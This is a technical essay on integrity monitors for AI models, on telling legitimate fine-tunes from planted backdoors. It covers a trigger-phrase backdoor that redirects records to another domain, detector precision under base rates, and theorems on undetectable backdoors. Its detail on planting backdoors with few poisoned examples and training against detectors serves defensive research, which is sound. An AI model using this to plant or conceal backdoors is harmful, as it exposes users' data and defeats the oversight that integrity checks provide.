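# Telling legitimate learning from tampering in monitors of AI model integrity

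## Model updates, backdoors and the cost of false alarms

A monitor of model integrity is a program that checks a neural network, the type of trained mathematical function behind today's language models, for signs of tampering. It may inspect the numbers that make up the network or the numbers the network computes while it runs. Legitimate training changes these numbers too. A company that teaches its model a new programming library changes millions of them, as does an attacker who teaches it to leak data. The monitor therefore has to distinguish between the two kinds of change, because flagging every change would raise false alarms and ignoring them all would miss attacks. Some of the criteria for doing this resemble ideas from immunology, the study of how bodies resist infection without destroying their own tissue. The resemblance can suggest hypotheses about neural networks, but it isn't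 evidence for them.

### Weights, activations and updates

A neural network consists mostly of *weights*, which are numbers stored in large tables called matrices. Training determines their values, which then stay fixed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model with 268 million weights, some 1,500 times. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of 640 numbers. These lists pass through 18 layers, each of which multiplies them by its weight matrices, applies simple nonlinear functions and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The model then scores each of the 262,144 tokens in its vocabulary and writes one that scores high.

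A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They vary with the input, but the weights do not. Someone inspecting activations therefore has to choose test text first and sees only the activations that text produces, while the weights can be inspected without any test text.

*Fine-tuning*, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it, adapts an already trained model to a particular task or domain by training it further. The trusted model at the start is the *base model* and the result is an *update*. If W₀ is a weight matrix of the base model and W₁ the same matrix in the update, the *weight difference* is

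$$\Delta W = W_1 - W_0,$$

and there is one such difference for every matrix. In a full fine-tune nearly all the entries can move. Bulut's full fine-tunes trained all 100 million weights in the 18 layers and left only the table of token representations and one small final component frozen.

Many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer computing resources. It leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that, up to a constant factor, ΔW = BA. For a 640 × 640 matrix, which has 409,600 entries, a rank of 8 makes B a 640 × 8 matrix and A an 8 × 640 matrix. Together they hold 10,240 numbers, or 2.5% as many. A supplier can ship these small matrices alone, as a *LoRA adapter*, for the user to combine with the base model. Whatever the input, this adapter can change the matrix's output only along eight directions, but that limit does not make the change harmless.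 All 48 of the adapters that Bulut trained on poisoned data learned the hidden rule.

### Poisoning and backdoors

*Poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. An attacker who can reach the model file may also edit the weights directly. The aim can be crude, such as making a spam filter useless. A subtler aim is to plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a particular feature of the input, the *trigger*, switches on.

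In Bulut's main example, a team uses a small model to write code for web requests. When a task asks for a record to go to billing.northwind.test, the model writes code that sends it there. After a poisoned update, it still does so unless the task contains a certain phrase, such as "This is for the Beech trial." Then the code sends the record to billing.northwind.invalid. Nobody can register an address with either ending, so the experiment could do no damage. In a real attack, the second address would be the attacker's server, and the record might be a customer's bill.

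Planting this backdoor takes few poisoned examples. The training data contained 600 web-request tasks, 200 of which included the phrase and had the wrong address in the answer. Bulut mixed these tasks with between 300 and 4,800 ordinary coding examples, so the poisoned share of the data ranged from 22% down to 4%. For comparison, Bulut also trained clean models with the same algorithm, settings and tasks, changing only the 200 wrong addresses to the right one.

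Bulut counted an update as backdoored only if it followed the hidden rule on at least 95% of test prompts with the phrase and on at most 2% of those without it. A tester who does not know the phrase will therefore find a competent coding assistant. Malware scanners do not help either. Microsoft explained in a February 2026 post on its own backdoor scanner that tools already exist for the familiar problem of malicious code hidden in a model's files, but a poisoned model has learned a conditional instruction that is stored in its weights.

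The redirect itself does not prove an attack either. A company that moves its servers to a new domain may ask a supplier for a model that writes the new address in place of the old one, and the supplier would train it on much the same kind of answers an attacker would use.

Models can also have backdoors that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes models that learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit such a *natural backdoor* much like a planted one. A *clean model* is therefore one in which nobody has planted anything, even if it has natural backdoors or other ordinary faults.

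### Who has to judge an update

Google (2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it for an application, and a third builds it into a product. These teams often belong to different companies. Whenever a model changes hands, somebody has to decide whether to accept the new weights, and the information available for that decision varies a good deal.

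A team that pays a contractor for a fine-tune may never see the training data, but it knows what it ordered and can write a *brief*, a statement of what the update is supposed to change. A developer who downloads a fine-tune from a public hub has only a stranger's description and, if the stranger names the base model truthfully, that model for comparison. Reese and colleagues say their programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations that buy models, download them or build on existing ones often have little or no view of the original training.

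A team that retrains its own model knows the purpose of the update and has the data and the weights from before and after. It is still exposed to tampering, because the data often come from outside. In all the real attacks that NIST lists, the owners ran the training themselves, and the attackers only had to supply examples and wait for the next update. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Google's Gmail spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a malware classification service, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it.

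Cryptography solves part of the problem. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which a publisher lists the hash of every file that belongs to a model and digitally signs the list. The recipient can then check who published the model and whether anyone has altered it since.

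Signing protects the model in transit but does not show what happened to it beforehand. Google says its guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure was trustworthy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes the same point about quantised models, which are copies with their weights rounded to fewer bits so that they run on ordinary computers. A third party often does the rounding, and if it inserts a backdoor, it can still validly sign the result. The study also found that two people who honestly repeat the same conversion on different machines can get files with different bytes, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean tampering.

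A fine-tuned model's hash is bound to differ from the base model's, because fine-tuning changes the weights. A single flipped bit, a month of useful training and a planted backdoor all change the hash, so comparing hashes can't show whether a change was legitimate.

### Measuring a detector

A detector tries to tell tampered models from clean ones, and two numbers describe how well it does. The *true positive rate* is the share of tampered models that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean models that it flags. Both are needed, because a detector could reach a true positive rate of 100% by flagging every model, or a false positive rate of zero by flagging none.

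Most detectors compute a score for each model and flag the model if its score exceeds a threshold the user chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more tampered models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, ten tampered and ten clean models make a hundred pairs, and if the tampered model scores higher in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.9.

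Researchers like the AUROC because it lets them compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but a user has to choose one. In Bulut's experiment, one simple score had a respectable AUROC of 0.838 but flagged none of the 47 backdoored models at the threshold fixed in advance.

### Ten poisoned updates in ten thousand

When an alarm goes off, the person who receives it wants to know how likely it is that this update is poisoned. Neither rate gives the answer. The share of flags that are right, called the *precision*, depends as well on how common poisoning is. If π is the poisoned share of all updates, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

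$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 updates are poisoned, and that a detector catches 85% of the poisoned updates and falsely flags 2.2% of the clean ones. On average, it raises 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 correct flags and 0.022 × 9,990 ≈ 220 false ones, so under 4% of its roughly 228 flags are correct.

The two rates are real. They come from Bulut's 2026 experiment on small models, in which a large language model that read a one-page summary of each weight difference flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. The 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. NIST considers poisoning hard to mount in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training, and its list of documented cases is short. But a backdoor that nobody has found cannot appear on such a list. It is therefore better to look at a range:

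| Poisoned updates in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 220 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 220 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 85 | 218 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 198 | 81% |

The detector is the same in every row, and so is its AUROC of 0.968, which sounds close to perfect. Overlooking how precision depends on prevalence is the *base-rate fallacy*, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits to a 1980 work by Bar-Hillel. The effect is just as strong in a neighbouring field. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that gave about twelve false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. At 0.1%, the rate in the worked example, only one in 250 of that detector's alerts would be right.

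The flags are still useful for deciding which updates to investigate. Before the test, the odds that a given update was poisoned were 1 to 999; after a flag, they are about 1 to 26. If a thorough investigation takes a specialist one working day, the 228 flagged updates would take about a year, and all 10,000 would take more than forty. But a flag of this kind is not strong enough evidence to reject the update, let alone accuse the supplier.

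A better true positive rate would hardly help. If the detector caught all ten poisoned updates, 10 flags in 230 would be right, still only 4.4%. The false positive rate has to fall. For half the flags to be right, it would have to be about 0.085%, or one clean update in roughly 1,200. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same pattern for defences against faked voices and video. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless traffic has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of the traffic is hostile. If only 0.1% is hostile, the defence must interfere with only 0.1% of harmless traffic to reach about the same precision.

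A rate this low is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector raises no false flags on n clean models, one can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate under 0.085% would therefore take about 3,500 clean updates with no false flags. Bulut's seven false flags in 320 are consistent, at the same confidence level, with a true rate as high as 4.07%, and at that rate only 2% of the flags in the worked example would be correct. Making and checking all 1,520 updates in that experiment took 38.5 hours on one workstation, so a few thousand more would be feasible for a model of that size, but few teams could afford to do the same for a model a thousand times larger.

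The false positive rate also depends on which clean models were tested. The study of hijacked agents found that the mix of harmless cases affected precision as much as the rarity of attacks did, because several detectors flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks. Bulut's 320 clean updates were all fine-tunes of one small model for writing code, with the same training settings. A public hub also receives models tuned for medical notes, role-play or Finnish, and the 2.2% rate may not hold for those.

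The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what follows a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a bank, where many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to calling the customer back before a large transfer, but not if it blocks routine calls. With model updates, a flag that only starts another test that needs few resources can be wrong 96% of the time and still be useful. A flag that delays a release has to be right more often, particularly if the release fixes a security fault.

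A second test can raise precision a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same two rates for both tests, about 7 poisoned and 5 clean updates out of the 10,000 would fail both, and precision would rise from under 4% to about 60%. However, nearly three of the ten poisoned updates would pass at least one test and get through. Repeating the same test does not bring this improvement. When Bulut had 31 summaries reviewed afresh, the verdict was the same all 31 times.

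### The comparison with immunity

The vertebrate immune system faces a similar problem. It must destroy bacteria, viruses and infected cells inside a body that keeps changing. Wounds heal, puberty and pregnancy introduce new proteins, and every meal brings foreign ones into the gut. An *antigen* is a molecule, or a fragment of one, that immune receptors can bind. A *T cell* is a white blood cell that carries many copies of one receptor. When an antigen fits that receptor, the T cell may kill infected cells or direct other immune cells. An *antigen-presenting cell* takes up proteins, cuts them into pieces and displays them for T cells to examine. *Tolerance* is the immune system's learned failure to attack something it could recognise. *Autoimmunity* is an immune attack on the body's own tissue, as in type 1 diabetes, where T cells destroy the cells that make insulin.

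A false positive is like autoimmunity, and a missed backdoor is like an undetected infection. Immunologists have argued for decades over whether foreignness or damage triggers an immune attack, and either answer suggests something that a monitor of AI models might look for. Whether this would find backdoors would have to be tested on models, because the analogy is inexact. An antigen is a physical object that a receptor can bind, whereas a backdoor can be spread across thousands of weights in many layers, mixed with everything else the model learned in the same training run. No one has identified a unit in a neural network that is equivalent to an antigen.

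## Whether tampering can be recognised from the model alone

Calling a model "tampered with" implies that its weights have changed, that the change is unusual, that it does damage, that nobody approved it, and that somebody meant harm. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and examining the weights alone can't establish all of them.

### Five properties that "tampered" runs together

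An update is *changed* if its weights differ from the base model's. Practically every fine-tune meets this condition.

An update is *unusual* if its weight difference is unlike those that honest fine-tuning produces. Judging this requires a set of *reference updates*, which are clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the result depends on which fine-tunes are in the set.

An update is *harmful* if using the updated model causes damage. The weights determine how the model responds to an input, but not who will use it or for what purpose. For example, a model that writes working attack code is useful in a security firm's laboratory but dangerous on a public website.

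An update is *unauthorised* if the person entitled to decide did not agree to it. This depends on a decision as well as on the update, and the law can treat it that way. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, retraining a high-risk system is a substantial modification only if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment. The same retraining may therefore count as a substantial modification or not, depending on what is in that assessment.

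Finally, an update is *malicious* if someone made it to deceive or do harm, which is a fact about a person. Tampering ordinarily means a deliberate change that is unauthorised and usually malicious. Lack of authorisation and malice are the two properties least related to anything a monitor can measure in a matrix.

The properties come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | Changed | Unusual | Harmful | Unauthorised | Malicious |
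|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | yes | perhaps | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest fine-tune that weakens safety training | yes | perhaps not | yes | the training no, the effect yes | no |
| Harmless hidden rule that proves ownership | yes | perhaps | no | depends on the contract | no |
| Shortcut learned from biased data | yes | perhaps not | if someone exploits it | nobody decided | no |
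| Narrow change that the owner ordered | yes | perhaps | no | no | no |

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its own letters to patients, and the model then refuses fewer dangerous requests. A monitor for harmful changes should flag this update, but anyone who treated the flag as evidence of an attack would wrongly accuse the clinic's staff.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a secret that gives a model's trainer hidden power over its outputs. They point out that the trainer could also use this secret to prove who trained the model, and the weights would be the same for either use.

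*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a tennis ball as an example of the shortcut. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tends to answer "tennis ball" when somebody adds one to a picture of something else. This is a natural backdoor, since nobody tampered with the training data.

A requested change can also have an unrequested one mixed into it. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) started from a published patch that alters a small number of a model's weights and greatly improves its mathematics. The study then changed only those same weights to add a harmless marker. The model writes the marker selectively, and only rarely on clean prompts. The gain in mathematics remained. The study covers one model and one patch, so it is little evidence of how common such patches might be. But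 a customer who made only the two easy checks, that the edit is small and that the mathematics has improved, would accept the patch with or without the marker.

### The argument from identical weights

Suppose a company really is running the Beech trial named in Bulut's trigger phrase and keeps its records on a separate server. It might order the same rule as the one in Bulut's backdoor, and its contractor might write the same training examples as an attacker. If the contractor and the attacker start from the same base model and use the same settings, hardware and random numbers, they can end up with identical weights. Those weights encode the second address but not who owns the server there.

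The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A detector that receives only weights gives identical weights the same verdict.
2. The same weights could result from a commissioned change and from a planted one.
3. So no such detector can always separate commissioned changes from planted ones.

The first premise is close to a definition. A detector that involves chance, such as a language model reading a summary, may answer differently on two occasions, but the probability of each answer is the same for both files. Running the model does not help, because its activations follow from the weights and the input. The base model and the reference updates do not help either, since they are the same in both cases. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, "the weights screen off the training process," so it should be possible to explain anything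 a model does without mentioning how the model was trained. That history still matters a great deal for deciding whether anyone ordered the behaviour. The way round the premise is to give the detector something besides weights, such as the training data or a brief.

The second premise needs only one pair of identical models, and the Beech trial provides one. Research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a model forget particular training data, has run into the same difficulty. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that training can sometimes reach the same weights with or without a given data point. When it does, the weights do not determine whether the model has "unlearned" that point. The match may be only approximate, though. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines two datasets as forgeable when they can lead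 to the same weights up to a small error at each training step. The Beech example does not need this tolerance, since both parties use the same data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests that auditors might catch a forged training history with statistical tests, but those tests would examine the batches of data that the trainer claims to have used.

The conclusion follows, but it rules out only a detector that is always right. A detector that is right 99% of the time would still be very useful. Let p₁(w) and p₀(w) be the probabilities that a planted and a commissioned update, respectively, have the weights w. Substituting them for the true and false positive rates in the formula for precision gives the probability that an update with these weights is planted. If companies never order rules like the Beech rule, p₀(w) is zero and the update is certainly planted. If they order such rules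 a hundred times as often as attackers plant them, the update is almost certainly commissioned, but nobody can determine that ratio from the file.

A detector's average performance depends on how much the two distributions overlap. The usual measure is the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On an even mix of planted and commissioned updates, the best possible detector errs with probability (1 − TV)/2, so a distance of 0.9 would allow an error rate of 5%.

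### Do real attacks look different?

The main reply to the argument is therefore statistical. Attackers and honest customers usually want different things, and the difference may leave traces in the weights. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, provides some evidence that it does. The study trained poisoned and benign models with the same recipe, but left the poisoned half of the data out for the benign models. At both model sizes tested, the poisoned model moved further from the base model than the benign one did, even after the same number of training steps. This test works only if the defender knows the training recipe.

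Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover the trigger itself from the weight difference. The method measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary and compares the result with a handful of clean fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. But an attacker who knew the method could train against it. When this countermeasure was tested on two models at each strength, the method never recovered the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time.

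Both studies compare models that have a hidden rule with models that lack one. Neither compares a planted rule with a legitimately ordered rule of the same form, which is the comparison the identical-weights argument is about. Bulut describes an experiment that comes closer to showing the problem. When a language model compared two updates, one of which redirected requests, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged one update at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored updates. It often found the changed address but not the trigger, and so did not call the change a backdoor. That seems reasonable, since a customer might have ordered the new address.

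The statistical reply works to the extent that customers rarely order things that look like attacks and attackers don't imitate customers' orders. It is plausible that customers rarely order secret phrases that redirect data, but attackers will imitate orders once they know what the detector measures.

### What a detector has to assume

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even a defender who holds the training data cannot tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The hat works as a trigger, yet every poisoned example is a plausible picture of a cat. A defender who removed these examples as suspicious would have to explain why other rare but real features should stay. The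 tennis ball, which no one planted, also works as a trigger.

This is an argument from examples and not a theorem, but it does explain a pattern in the research. Some defences assume that poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the network's activations, others that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues make an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. If g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when k other training examples have it too, the feature's strength is

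$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more such example. To see how this behaves, they put a small red square on 1% of the images in another standard dataset and trained 100,000 models on random halves of it. The assumption is attractive because it is tied to the attack's success: if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger. By the same token, the method would flag a natural feature that happened to be the strongest. It finds what an attacker could exploit, which may be more useful to a defender than knowing whether someone put it there.

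Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that backdoor detection requires assumptions. In their setting, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀. An attacker replaces some share of them with examples from another distribution, which produces a mixture P₁. A detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean data, and must decide whether the N training examples came from P₀ or P₁. Half the models are poisoned, so guessing is wrong half the time.

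If the detector also had the training data and knew both distributions, its lowest possible error would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0^N, P_1^N),$$

where the superscript N means a whole dataset of N examples. This can be close to zero. But suppose that the detector does not know the attacker's distribution, that there is no limit to the number of possible data values, and that clean and poisoned data may overlap. Then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. That remains true if it has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. For finite data, the requirements are so large that universal detection is feasible only for very small tables.

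The theorem applies only to universal detection, since it concerns the worst attack for each detector, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in particular settings. A detector has to be built on assumptions about what attackers do, whether or not its designers state them. Pichler and colleagues also observe that nearly all the defences they considered had been tested only on backdoored models, so their false positive rates were unknown.

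### Catching the trigger instead of the model

An easier task is to check, while the model is running, whether a particular input has triggered a backdoor. ARC expects this to be far easier than judging a model without running it, because the defender has the triggering input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as a game. Let F be a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

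1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can inspect the function's full description.

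The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The game is winnable because the attacker must choose f before seeing the random trigger in step 2. Consider functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could let f answer 1 on the trigger and let f* answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function with one random exceptional input, together with an unrelated random input. Because the two cases would have identical distributions, no defender could do better than guess. This example proves a simple case of the earlier argument from identical weights.

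How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. Its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can answer 1 for a small number and 0 for a larger one. For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

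$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from its own outputs. The defender draws a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from these labels and uses it to predict the output for the input being checked. Each sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input that the attacker altered. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and flags the input if the majority vote of the predictions differs from the suspect function's output. Learning from m examples gives an error of at most VC(F)/m, so at this sample size the bound is proportional to VC(F) × ε. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to catch in this game, because the defender can use larger samples that are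 still unlikely to include an altered input.

If VC(F) × ε is large, the defence fails. The attacker can pick a set of inputs that the class can label in any way and change the answer on one of them, and the answers on the others don't reveal the change. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so for them the bound guarantees a defence only against backdoors that fire extremely rarely.

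Another obstacle is that the general strategy takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn, but that none exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits if certain cryptographic tools exist. One of these tools is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.

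Their result on decision trees is more encouraging. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, each depending on the previous answer, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If inputs are random strings of bits, a given leaf at depth k receives one input in 2ᵏ. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf, in either the original tree or the altered one. But a tree with few leaves seldom sends a random input to a deep one. With 1,000 leaves, the chance of ending at depth 20 or more is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender therefore only has to run the tree once on an input and raise the alarm if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

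This defence involves no learning and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it uses how the model computed its answer. Nobody has an equivalent for neural networks. The obvious approach is to look for rare combinations of values at individual components, but the paper gives a counterexample. It describes a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every component regularly receives every combination of values on random inputs. A monitor using this approach would miss the backdoor.

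The game also does not let attackers choose their trigger, as real attackers can. Bulut's phrases, for example, were not drawn at random from ordinary coding tasks. A proof that defence is possible against random triggers does not show that it is possible against an attacker who picks a convenient one.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Christiano and colleagues studied models while they run because of an earlier negative result about detecting tampering in models that are not running. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A malicious company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by slightly altering the application. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish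 classifiers made this way from classifiers made by the honest training procedure. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Undetectability is *black-box* if the detector may only query the classifier, and *white-box*, which is stronger, if the detector may also read every weight.

The black-box result covers any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor such that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, so testing alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

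The white-box result is much narrower. It covers two types of simple network with random features and assumes that certain problems in lattice mathematics and statistics are hard to solve. In these cases, having both the weights and the training data does not help an efficient detector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas the weights of a pretrained model do not follow a known distribution.

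*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the result to general neural networks and language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the proof also requires honest models to contain obfuscated programs, which is not how anyone trains models today. According to the same paper, there is now also a white-box result for pretrained image classifiers.

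Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a different class of models. Their backdoored and honest models are so close in total variation distance that no detector could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. It also covers only one type of backdoor, which lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output. Today's language models do not meet the first-layer condition, since training adjusts their early layers along with the rest.

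These theorems show that no method of inspecting weights can work for every model and every attacker. All but the last depend on cryptographic assumptions. None of them shows that an ordinary poisoned fine-tune is undetectable.

### Poisoning has to be learned

In all these proofs, the attacker controls more than the labels of the training data. For example, they may set weights directly or choose the random numbers that training uses. An attacker who can only poison data has to teach the model the trigger rule. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference is decisive.

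Suppose a rule V decides which inputs are triggers and affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the trained model reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned V from those examples. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with a similar number of labelled examples could learn any rule it does plant by running the same procedure.

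Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with equally large samples reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, and both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised much of their training data but could not recognise new triggers.

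The proof makes the strong assumption that the defender has representative examples of triggers. A company that has just received an update does not know whether there is a trigger. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule differs from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender can partly make up for missing examples by searching the suspect model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear, labels obtained this way were good enough for sets of up to eight strings, but the defender needed roughly three times as many examples for sets of three or more. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

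The result matters most to a team that retrains its own model on outside data, because attackers can then tamper only with the data. If they do so by changing labels, they cannot plant the known cryptographic backdoors. A team that accepts finished weights from a stranger lacks this protection, since the stranger could have set the weights to any values.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

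Since detection may be impossible, one can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers, going back to zero after some maximum as a clock does, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, one can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y, but the program has worked on random numbers instead of the original pair. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone looking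 for the faulty inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that are accurate on average but may give an attacker's answer on chosen inputs. When the right answers are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can get a safe answer for one input without querying the model there, where the attacker may have corrupted the answer. The defender instead queries the model at two random points on a straight line with that input, extends the line through the two answers to the input, and takes the median result over many repetitions. The number of queries does not grow with n, the number of values in an input, but the model must be more accurate as n grows. For a final error of at most δ, the model's error must be at most δ/(20n) on almost all inputs. With 100 values per input, that is 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final answer.

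The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be essentially those of a clean model chosen without reference to the suspect one. This guarantee needs no assumption about the attacker. Anyone can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but the defender has to assume that the right answers have a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. The attacker here chooses the input but not the distribution of inputs, whereas in the game of Christiano and colleagues the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is picked at random.

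Nobody knows a comparable form for the right answer to a request for computer code, so the method does not yet apply to language models. The usual alternative is to train the suspect model a little more on clean data, hoping to weaken the backdoor. Khilar tried this on 17 backdoored models, and after one pass through the data the triggers still worked 99% of the time. An edit aimed at the token identified by the weight-reading method reduced the average to 14%, but that edit relied on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that their black-box backdoors can survive further training.

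Even a perfect version of the cleaning procedure could do harm, because it removes rare departures from a simple rule, regardless of who put them there. If the owner ordered an exception for a handful of inputs, as the company with the Beech trial did, the procedure would remove that exception along with any backdoor.

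## Self and nonself: flagging what differs from a trusted baseline

Every detector needs assumptions, and the simplest is that a trusted baseline shows what is normal and anything different is suspect. Immunologists explained immune tolerance this way in the mid-twentieth century, computer scientists turned the explanation into an algorithm in 1994, and several current monitors apply the same assumption to the activations of language models. The assumption's obvious weakness is that legitimate things can also differ from the baseline.

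### Burnet's theory and the thymus

An animal's immune receptors have to bind molecules that none of its ancestors met, so it cannot inherit a separate receptor for each one. Instead, its body makes receptors largely at random. Developing T cells shuffle and join segments of their receptor genes, which gives nearly every cell a different receptor. Some of these receptors will inevitably bind the body's own molecules.

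In 1949 Frank Macfarlane Burnet and Frank Fenner proposed that an animal learns early in life which molecules belong to it. Rupert Billingham, Leslie Brent and Peter Medawar tested this in 1953 by injecting mouse fetuses with cells from another strain. Several of the mice, when grown, kept skin grafts from that strain that ordinary mice would soon reject. "Self" therefore includes whatever was present while the immune system was learning, even if it came from another animal.

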